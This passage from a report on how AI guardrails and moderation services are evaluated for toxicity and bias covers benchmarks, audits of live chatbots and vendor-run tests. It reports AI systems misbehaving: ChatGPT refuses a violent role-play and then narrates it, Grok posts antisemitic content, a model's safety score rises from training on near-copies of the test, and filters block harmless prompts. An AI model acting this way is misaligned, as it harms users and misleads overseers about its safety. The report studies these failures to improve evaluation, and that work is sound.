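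Kang and colleagues also report that smaller guards can beat larger ones, citing the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which had a higher average F1 score than the eight-billion-parameter version. This seems to be a quirk of the measure. Half the texts in the test are harmful, so a guard that flagged half the texts at random would have a recall and an F1 score of about 50%. The small guard's figures are between 44% and 54% in every area, which suggests it did little better than guessing. The larger guard flagged far fewer texts in some areas, but most of its flags were correct. In a real service, where most messages are harmless, the small guard would be almost useless.

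They also conclude that guards tend to miss harm in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the social media tests, average precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 70%, while average recall (the share of violations that are flagged) was 48%. But a guard with exactly those figures would still flag about 20% of the harmless texts.

Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a guardrail company that also helped fund the study. None of the company's products were among the 19 guardrails tested.

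#### The same policy in English and Farsi

A company can write its own policy for some guards, but the language the policy is written in may affect the verdict. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered the questions, and three guards judged every answer against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. A researcher fluent in Farsi also scored the answers.

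The guard Glider rates answers on a five-point scale. Changing only the language of the policy moved its score by two points or more for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. A guard based on GPT-5 nano, which passes or fails each answer, changed its verdict for 10% to 21% of answers. FlowJudge's score moved by two points or more for at most 3% of answers, but it gave nearly every answer a high score, so its stability may just reflect leniency.

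Some of these changes may not be due to language. Glider scored each answer only once under each policy, and its score might also have changed if it had been run twice with the English policy. The GPT-5 nano figures are averages of three runs, but the published comparison doesn't show how often that guard's results differed between runs under the same policy.

The gap between FlowJudge and the human scores is more worrying. The researcher rated Mistral Small's answers lower in Farsi than in English, at 3.55 against 4.10 out of 5. FlowJudge's scores barely reflected this difference, because it overrated the Farsi answers by 1.18 points and the English ones by only 0.43. Farsi speakers would therefore have received worse answers and had less protection from them. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o but almost absent for Gemini. The test used only 30 questions and one human judge, so these results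 are an early warning and the size of the gap is not a reliable estimate.

The guards' explanations contained errors as well. Glider criticised one answer for terms that weren't in it, and a guard using the Farsi policy assumed a user was Syrian although the question didn't mention nationality. Guards also approved laws and contact details they couldn't check. A follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026), describes a session where 35 people compared guards with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but one of the two models named in the account hardly ever used its tools, so the agreement doesn't show that searching makes little difference.

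### Why an accurate classifier may prevent little harm

A benchmark can only measure how well a guard matches the labels. If people label texts by their wording, a high score may be weak evidence that the guard can identify harmful effects. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that a detector can sort texts perfectly by a label based on wording and still perform at or below chance when sorting them by their consequences. The harm of an insult is usually clear from its wording, so the problem should be smaller for insults than for hidden instructions. It remains when someone quotes a slur to report abuse, or when a polite reply steers women away from engineering.

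The larger problem is that Waibl and colleagues test each guard without a chatbot. They do this deliberately, so that the results don't depend on a particular chatbot. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it means that a guard gets full credit for blocking a hateful prompt even if a chatbot would have answered it with a polite objection.

As a result, the guard with higher recall can be less useful. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to five of 100 hateful prompts. One guard catches 95 of the prompts but misses those five. Another catches only 60, including the five. The first guard would score higher on any of these benchmarks, but only the second would prevent the harmful replies. Real guards are unlikely to differ so neatly, but only a test of the marginal effect can show where they fall between these extremes.

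Tests on replies are closer to what users see, but the replies in BELLS-O came from an uncensored model. Another model then paraphrased them, which removed hedges and sometimes made the harm more obvious. Qwen3Guard caught 96% of these replies. Recall could be much lower on the subtler replies that may remain after alignment training.

In BELLS's one comparison between models' judgement and their behaviour, Mariaccia and colleagues found that chatbots often answered prompts they had themselves classified as harmful, in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. This suggests that a model used as a guard could block some requests that it would answer as a chatbot. But the researchers counted answers whether or not they were harmful, and a chatbot can recognise a question as hateful and still reply to it well.

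### What a comparison with training would need

A benchmark that compared a guardrail with alignment training would need to test at least four systems on the same prompts: a model before alignment training, the same model after it, and each of those with the guardrail added. Researchers could then measure the effect of the guardrail alone, the effect of the training alone, and how much the guardrail adds after the training.

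Judges would score the replies that reach the user, without knowing which system produced them. Any classifier used for scoring would have to be unrelated to the guardrail and to any reward model used in training, to avoid circular scoring. A refusal or change of subject shouldn't automatically count as a success, so the prompts would have to include plenty of ordinary messages and difficult but harmless ones, such as a request for help answering a racist email.

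Researchers can make either method stricter, so they would also need to test each at several levels of strictness and compare how much harm remains when both refuse the same share of harmless requests.

Such a test would have to be large. If 0.6% of a trained model's replies are harmful and a guardrail halves that, researchers would need about 7,800 replies from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BELLS-O, by comparison, has 1,100 harmful prompts. Researchers can save effort by storing one model's replies and running the guardrail over them, but they have to generate new replies for each model with different training.

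Measuring bias would require another set of prompts that differ only in the user's group, dialect or language, with many replies to each. It would also require paraphrases that leave the group unchanged, as a control.

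## Audits of live products and moderation services

Anyone can audit a live chatbot by sending it messages and reading the replies. This tests the product people use, with its model, hidden instructions, filters and account settings working together. It can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, such as a filter that never switches on for the users who need it.

Outside auditors usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a guardrail. Identical wording across many refusals suggests a canned message, but a trained model can also repeat itself. Without the company's logs or a way to switch the guardrail off, auditors can't calculate the guardrail's share of refusals or its marginal effect. They also choose their own prompts, so the failure rates they report don't show how often ordinary users see something harmful.

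Some companies sell their filters as separate moderation services. Auditors can test these directly, though only as classifiers.

### Five commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jigsaw's Perspective. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled English text. The hatred in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implicit hatred, such as a ToxiGen sentence that ties a person's worth to their melanin without naming a race. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts each service flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

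| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / about 54 |
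| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, but the accuracy and F1 score it reports for the same test both imply about 54%, so the table uses 54%.

Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts and missed more than a third of the hateful ToxiGen sentences. Results on one dataset poorly predicted results on the others. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which was published by its developer, Jigsaw, but missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen.

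Some of these mistakes come from the threshold rather than the classifier's ability. On ToxiGen, Perspective usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones (its AUC was 0.83), so an operator could catch much more of this hate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped much. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's documentation helps customers choose a threshold, while the other services mostly leave them to work it out.

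#### Which groups the mistakes affect

The services tended to over-flag text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. A website that deleted everything it flagged would have removed at least 185 non-toxic texts. The services more often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

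Differences like these could arise because the texts about one group are harder to classify. To check, the researchers replaced the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant group in the same sentence and compared the scores. They tested about 26,000 pairs of template sentences and 9,000 pairs based on HateXplain posts. On average, the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Words for Latino people usually got lower scores than "white" did, possibly because the services had learned from few examples of hate against Latinos. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

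Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, between 6% and 27% of the false positives were neutral sentences that the service seemed to flag just for naming a group. Another 6% to 9% were replies opposing hate, and up to 10% used reclaimed slurs. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses. Guard models showed the same weaknesses in laboratory tests.

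Part of the measured error comes from the labels. The two readers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not. They were unsure about many more. The audit covers old versions of the services. OpenAI's model dated from March 2023. Amazon and Microsoft didn't disclose which version they were running.

### Over-blocking

When a moderation service guards a chatbot, its false positives become blocked messages or replies. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier, more direct test of this, in which Mahomed and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT models write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows and ran them through OpenAI's content moderation. It flagged a substantial portion of them, and some genres more than others. Television drama is full of violence and crime, so many of the flags may have been correct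 under the policy as written. But a filter that flags summaries of popular programmes will hinder people writing fiction.

Over-blocking can also drive people away. Research by Heung and colleagues, cited in the 2025 audit, found that wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from the platforms. Benchmarks that count false positives don't measure this effect, because messages people decide not to send never reach the filter.

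### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests from before and after the launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about media. Its testers had already assessed ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so they repeated the same prompts from late August through September. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total.

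The assessment did not test for hate speech and mostly covered mental health, homework and parental controls. The results closest to toxic or abusive content came from role-play. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit first-person violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. When testers asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't play the scene, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It also played a father at a carnival during a shooting, after promising to keep the violence non-graphic. Testers had gotten past the same rule before the launch.

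ChatGPT responded inconsistently to a casual slur. When a tester dismissed a reply as "so gay", it joked back without objecting. On another account, it explained that using the word as an insult can be disrespectful. Two replies are too few to estimate how often each reaction occurs, but the difference between them shows that a single test of a prompt is weak evidence.

ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. The institute listed this among the safeguards that had held up, but the earlier refusals mean it can't be attributed to the new teen mode. Auditors who tested only after the launch could easily have credited the new settings. The accounts also already had some protection, since OpenAI had introduced parental controls in 2025 and a version for under-18s in January 2026.

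On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a referral, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute notes that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so some or all of these changes may have come from the model rather than teen mode. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that didn't need one.

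The audit also found that ChatGPT's teen filters can fail to protect a child because they never turn on, a failure that no benchmark of classifier accuracy could detect. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from behaviour, so testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then talked about middle school, lockers and being 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, none of the accounts had switched to the teen version, even though ChatGPT sometimes stated the user's age correctly in its replies.

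#### OpenAI's reply

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) includes OpenAI's response. The company said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. It told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions.

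The objection is serious for the test of parental alerts, in which more than a dozen new accounts triggered no alerts. It matters much less for the role-play results, because ChatGPT's replies to a teenager don't depend on whether a parent's alerts are active. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. The institute showed OpenAI a draft and corrected some facts, but says the company had no control over its findings.

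### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network, X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to CBS News, it also made antisemitic comments about a woman it had misidentified. When users pointed out the mistake, Grok admitted it but continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

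xAI said the cause was an update to code that runs before the chatbot, "independent of the underlying language model", in an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives more of xAI's account. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally brought back some old instructions. It stayed live for 16 hours, until the company temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. One of the old instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains.

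Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had made another change a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, when it told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thinks Grok's training probably contributed as well. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness in the model than a coding error.

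By xAI's account, the fault began in the instructions that the company adds to each prompt. Stronger alignment training might still have made the model refuse to praise Hitler, whatever tone it was copying, and an output filter could have blocked the posts before anyone saw them. Guard models generally detect open hatred, such as "MechaHitler", much better than they detect stereotypes. On the day of the posts, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This suggests that xAI previously had no such filter for Grok's posts on X, or had one that didn't work.

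The company also deleted the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new instructions. Because it made all these changes at once, no one can tell from Grok's later behaviour how much the hate-speech check contributed.

### Measuring a guardrail in a live product

Neither the ChatGPT for Teens case nor the Grok case includes a before-and-after comparison that isolates a guardrail's effect on toxicity or bias. The Grok case is closer to an experiment on instructions, because xAI says the instructions changed while the model stayed the same. It illustrates how a small change outside the model can make a product far more toxic, but nobody sampled the posts at random or measured how many harmful posts Grok would normally have written.

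A company could measure a filter's effect by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without it, keeping the model and instructions the same for both groups. But if only one reply in 1,000 is toxic without the filter, people would have to rate about 47,000 replies from each group to have a good chance of detecting that the filter halves the rate. The company would also deliberately expose some users to replies it could have blocked.

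The company could avoid both problems by keeping the replies that an output filter blocks and having people rate them. The harmful replies would measure the filter's marginal effect, and the rest would be its false positives. For a filter that checks users' messages, the company would have to let the model answer the blocked messages without showing users the answers. Outsiders can't do any of this without the company's help. Checking for bias would be harder, because the company would have to find out whose harmless messages the filter blocks most often. For that, it would need to know which groups its users belong to, or guess from clues such as dialect.

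## Guardrail vendors that evaluate their own products

Only the vendor can see everything its guardrail blocks, so much of the published evidence on commercial guardrails comes from vendors. NeuralTrust publishes results for its own four guard models, including one for toxicity, and Fiddler AI (2025) has compared guardrails on speed, cost and accuracy. Such reports can mislead even when every number is correct, because the vendor decides what to measure and publish.

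### How accurate figures can mislead

A vendor can make its guardrail look more effective by testing it on a model with little alignment training, which produces far more harmful output than a customer's chatbot would. It can also test on text that resembles the guard's training data, or try many blocking thresholds on the test prompts and report only the best result. If it reports recall without a false positive rate, a guard that blocks everything looks perfect. If it uses the guard to score its own results, any harm the guard misses goes uncounted. An unrealistic set-up can have a larger effect than any of these. WildGuard's apparent benefit grew three- to sixfold when it received requests without their disguise.

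Vendors can also leave out bad results. Suppose a guard's true recall averages 80% across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the vendor runs ten benchmarks with 100 harmful prompts each and publishes only the three best results, those three will average about 91%. Even if true recall were exactly 80% on every benchmark, chance alone would raise the average of the best three to about 84%.

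Some companies have criticised these habits themselves. In *GATE AI*, published by their employer, Constellation Network, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain that published tests of jailbreak detectors often use a threshold tuned separately for each dataset and omit the settings behind the results. They instead use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after tuning on the other four. They also ran a version that kept near-identical prompts in the same part, so that a detector wasn't tested on prompts almost the same as those used to tune it.

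### Palo Alto Networks on its competitors' filters

Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems, and customers have more reason to buy them if the guardrails built into cloud platforms are inadequate. The company's research team, Unit 42, tested three of those platforms in early 2025 for *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*. The team ran the same language model on each platform with every safety filter at its strictest setting, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that human judges had found successful in earlier tests.

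| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Replies to jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 0 |

The first two columns of results are for filters that check prompts, and the last is for filters that check replies.

Platform 2 did well, blocking 91% of the attacks and only six harmless prompts. Platform 3 was the only one of the three that frequently blocked harmless prompts, although according to the report's opening summary, guardrails "across different systems frequently misclassified harmless queries as threats". Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. An operator would probably notice that problem quickly and relax the setting.

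No platform's output filter prevented more than two harmful replies to these prompts, largely because the model refused many of the jailbreak prompts itself, according to Unit 42. The benefit of the input filters is harder to judge because the main results count blocked prompts without showing how many the model would have answered harmfully. Platform 2's 112 blocks could have prevented a lot of harm or very little. The prompts also covered hate speech, hacking, weapons and other subjects, and the tables don't separate the results by subject.

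Unit 42 is open about its employer's interest, as its summary advertises the company's products. It names the public datasets it drew on. It withholds the names of the platforms it tested to maintain impartiality, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test and the platforms from responding to it.

### TrueFoundry's benchmark

TrueFoundry sells a gateway that connects a company's AI applications to guardrails from several providers. TrueFoundry has no obvious reason to prefer one provider to another, but it benefits if customers think they need more than one.

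Kumar (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, tested guardrails through the gateway on three tasks, each using 400 samples that TrueFoundry assembled by hand. The table shows the results for content moderation. Kumar doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from the other figures and the test's 162 harmful and 238 harmless samples.

| Provider | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
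|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87.7% | 92.2% | 0.899 | 5.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.757 | 12.6% |
| PromptFoo | 56.8% | 61.7% | 0.592 | 23.9% |

OpenAI's precision of 92% depends on harmful texts making up 40% of the test. If only one message in 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of flagged messages would be harmful.

The missing column matters even more for the second task, detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Kumar reports that a guardrail from Pangea had a recall of 99% and an F1 score of 0.853, and would "occasionally" flag legitimate questions about security. By the same calculation, it flagged 66 of the 200 harmless questions, about a third, which is more often than "occasionally" suggests. TrueFoundry had deliberately chosen questions that resembled attacks, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

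Kumar concludes that no single provider is best at every task, which is also the best argument for buying a gateway. The conclusion may well be true, but the data can't support it because two of the three tasks had only one provider each.

Another concern is that TrueFoundry labeled each sample with a separate correct answer for each provider, on the grounds that providers can legitimately disagree about borderline cases. This could count a guardrail's mistakes as correct because they match its own policy. It may have made little difference to the moderation results, since all three providers' figures fit the same total of 162 harmful samples. Kumar describes the categories in detail but doesn't mention publishing the samples or the testing code, so outsiders can't check the labels.

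The moderation ranking has some outside support. In BELLS-O, OpenAI's filter also had higher recall than Azure's overall, though not on hate speech.

### Wildflare GuardRail

*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) introduces Wildflare GuardRail, which checks prompts for unsafe content and replies for hallucinations (false or invented statements). Chaoyang He works at TensorOpera AI, an AI platform company, and Han and Avestimehr work at universities. The guardrail's models are fine-tuned from Fox-1, a small language model that the team describes as its own.

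The team trained its detector of unsafe prompts on samples from 15 public datasets and tested it on a different one, ToxicChat, which is better practice than testing on more of the same data. They report that the detector performed about as well as OpenAI's moderation service, but they show the scores only in a chart.

Another headline result is more misleading. According to the abstract, a simple tool handles malicious web links in replies with 100% accuracy. In the detailed results, the tool found every link but correctly judged whether links were safe only 83% of the time. The test used about 30 texts, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy just under 90%. The tool could also look links up in Google's database of dangerous sites, whereas the systems it was compared with were weak competition, being general language models such as Mistral 7B.

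Han and colleagues report that a third model, which repairs hallucinated answers, fixed 80.7% of them. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same collection, HaluEval, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would handle other kinds of error.

Han and colleagues' system doesn't check replies for toxicity. They say that established language models are generally safe and unlikely to write toxic text, while hallucinations are common. They are therefore selling a guardrail on the assumption that alignment training already prevents most toxic output, and they didn't test that assumption.

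The paper lists He's employer under the title, but its main text has no statement of financial interests. Han and colleagues describe Wildflare as open source and list the public datasets behind it, which makes their work easier to check than TrueFoundry's. They also compare seven moderation systems on six features, and only Wildflare has all six. However, they chose the features themselves, which made this result easier to achieve.

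### Red Hat's comparison with Jev

Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, says in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) that it develops and supports NeMo Guardrails in partnership with NVIDIA. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), Red Hat researcher Geada shows customers how to test a guardrail on widely used collections of risky prompts before deploying it.

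In October 2026, Red Hat compared its guardrails with Jev, a competitor's product. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) compares them on safety performance, cost and speed.

A company can easily favor its own product in a comparison like this without meaning to, because its engineers know how to tune their own guardrails and may leave a rival on its default settings. That could greatly affect Jev's results. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, written with Hamel Husain, Saha (2026) warns that people often use the default threshold of 0.5 for decision models without checking whether it suits their task. In the university test of Jev, a higher threshold greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts but let more harmful ones through. The threshold and the amount of tuning each product received are therefore the first things to check in a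 vendor's ranking of its own guardrail against Jev.

### Developers' figures and independent ones

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is one of the few guard models with both developer-reported figures and several outside tests. On Meta's internal benchmark, it had an F1 score of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 0.805 and 15.2% for GPT-4. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, repeats these figures from Meta's documentation and reports that nobody has published an independent reproduction.

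Outside tests on other data have mostly given lower scores. For hateful posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.90, and Kang and colleagues measured 0.777. Majumdar and colleagues also measured a false positive rate of 19% across all their texts.

Part of such a gap can come from the share of test texts that are harmful, because the F1 score depends on it. A guard with a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 4% would have an F1 score of about 94% if half the texts were harmful, but about 81% if a tenth were.

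| Share of texts that are harmful | F1 score of the same guard |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 7% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.31 |

ToxicChat, a dataset of real messages to a chatbot, is about 7% toxic. A developer who tests on an even mix of toxic and non-toxic messages can therefore report a score of 0.94 while an outsider who tests on real traffic reports 0.75, and both scores can be correct.

Half of the texts in Kang and colleagues' test were harmful, but changing the mix of harmful and harmless texts alone doesn't affect a false positive rate, so the rise from 4% to 19% must have another cause. The most likely cause is the content of the texts, since Kang and colleagues' harmless texts closely resemble harmful ones and many of Majumdar and colleagues' texts concern stereotypes. These differences could account for the whole gap, and the score of 0.90 on hateful posts suggests that Meta's figure is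 roughly right for open hatred. Someone outside Meta would have to run the guard on Meta's own test set to rule out exaggeration, but an operator would learn more from a test on messages like those its users send.

Other tests also give only mixed support to Meta's claim that Llama Guard 3 beats GPT-4. GPT-4 beat every specialised guard in the first BELLS benchmark, although that test included Llama Guard 4 rather than Llama Guard 3. However, the general-purpose Llama model in Majumdar and colleagues' test raised far more false alarms than Llama Guard 3, as GPT-4 did in Meta's test.

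#### Testing in partnership with a vendor

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* falls between a vendor's test and an independent one. The company ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. The benchmark used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the company published the instructions it gave the guard models.

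This openness lets readers find choices that could have affected the ranking. NVIDIA's guards ran with NVIDIA's documented formats. Google's ShieldGemma needs the operator to supply a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote one, which it acknowledges covers more than the four categories Google advertises. The Allen Institute developed both WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets, and WildGuard, one of the guards tested. None of this shows that NVIDIA influenced the result. The test covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the guards catch toxic replies.

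### Sponsorship in medicine

Nobody seems to have systematically compared vendors' tests of guardrails with independent ones, but medical researchers have made the equivalent comparison for drugs and devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding.

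Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, with a 95% interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low.

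The usual checks for flawed methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Unit 42's warning about frequent false alarms and the 100% figure in the Wildflare abstract also don't match the results they are meant to summarize.

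Medical Xpress (2017) reports the review's list of ways a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to reporting only favourable results. Most of them apply equally to guardrail studies. A drug company can compare its product with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the current treatment, and a guardrail vendor can similarly use an unaligned model as its baseline.

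The bias could be larger in guardrail tests than in drug trials, because drug companies work under much stricter rules. It could also be easier to correct, because an outsider can rerun a guardrail test in hours if the vendor releases the prompts, while a drug trial takes years and involves patients. The medical figures may also partly reflect selection, since companies are likely to pay for trials they expect to succeed. Guardrail vendors have the same incentive when they choose benchmarks.

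### The case for vendors' tests

Vendors can answer questions that outsiders can't, because they or their customers have the replies that a filter blocked. Vendors also know how to configure their guardrails, whereas an outside tester might underrate a product by using an old version or a poor setting.

A financial interest doesn't show that a result is wrong. Several vendors have published results that don't favor their own products. Unit 42 reported that one platform's built-in filter blocked 91% of attacks with hardly any false alarms, which gives customers little reason to buy another filter. Two of the outside tests of guard models also came from teams with ties to guardrail companies, Tuteliq and Virtue AI. Kang and colleagues left Virtue AI's products out of their comparison, which avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but the company still benefits if its competitors look weak.

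The companies that train models also evaluate their own products. Anthropic measured the effects of its own training on Claude, and the Qwen team tested a chatbot that it had trained with its own guard model. Academics, too, want their own methods to do well. Discounting only the guardrail vendors' results would therefore bias the comparison towards training.

Some companies, such as Enkrypt AI, sell both guardrails and alignment data. In *LLM Fine-Tuning & Safety Alignment (Part 2)*, written for Enkrypt AI, Singh (2024) reports that training on 1,000 of the company's examples cut a model's toxicity from 21% to 7% without lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Singh doesn't identify the toxicity test, give the number of prompts or report how often the trained model refused harmless requests. The MMLU result doesn't rule out such refusals, because a model can answer exam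 questions normally and still refuse a harmless question about racism. This evidence for alignment training is weaker than the evidence in any of the four guardrail cases.

Companies can also find faults in their own tests. Anthropic, for example, reported that training Claude on near-copies of a safety test had improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits, when it could have reported only the better score.

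### Which remedies would help

Readers need to know who paid for a test, and telling them is easy. But disclosure doesn't tell them which way the result is wrong, or by how much. Standard checks may not reveal this either, since sponsored medical studies look sound on most of them. The published precision, recall and sample counts revealed that Pangea's guardrail flagged a third of harmless questions, which readers could not have learned from knowing what TrueFoundry sells. Requiring vendors to publish the number of correct and incorrect decisions, separately for harmful and harmless texts, would add almost no work.

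Open data and code let outsiders correct bad labels, try other thresholds and add missing competitors. But developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, after which a high score means little. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose discarding a benchmark's result when a measure of this contamination reaches 0.40. They would also require evaluators to report negative results and the uncertainty in each score, and to declare each measure's weight before scoring. They acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice. A third party could avoid much of the contamination by keeping its prompts secret until the test is over.

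Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before collecting the data, so they can't quietly change the measure or drop a bad result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The paper's own preregistered study, which scored about 60,000 responses from six models, shows how much results can depend on researchers' choices. Asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice changed safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two forms need different scoring methods. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing some of them.

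Gringras found that some of his preregistered questions didn't measure sycophancy as intended, so he added new ones in a public addendum and kept the old ones as a control. He also discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, was the main model he used to help build the testing software. He released the code so that others could repeat the work with a different model.

Preregistration would probably work less well for guardrail vendors than for drug companies. Guard models take so little compute to run that a vendor could try every benchmark in private, then preregister only those where its product scored best. Preregistration would prevent this only if the vendor hadn't seen the test prompts, so someone else would have to hold them.

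#### Independent verification

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, examine independent verification organisations as a stronger remedy. These are licensed bodies of experts that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. They write that the leading AI companies now largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing and what they can publish, and that evaluators often have little time and limited access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

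The central difficulty is payment, because an evaluator that depends on the company it tests for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues therefore discuss ways to separate who pays from who evaluates. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting tested. This limit would suit guardrails well, because vendors update them without asking customers, and a guard that works in English may fail in Arabic.

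Several American states passed laws on AI verification in 2026, but these would do little to check claims that a guardrail reduces toxicity. California created an official designation for verification bodies but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut's pilot programme will select up to five such bodies, and Virginia is studying whether they are feasible. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to also cover everyday harms and the companies that deploy AI. They have an interest too, since they work for organisations such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, which could gain work or influence if demand for independent evaluation grows.

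#### Action by regulators

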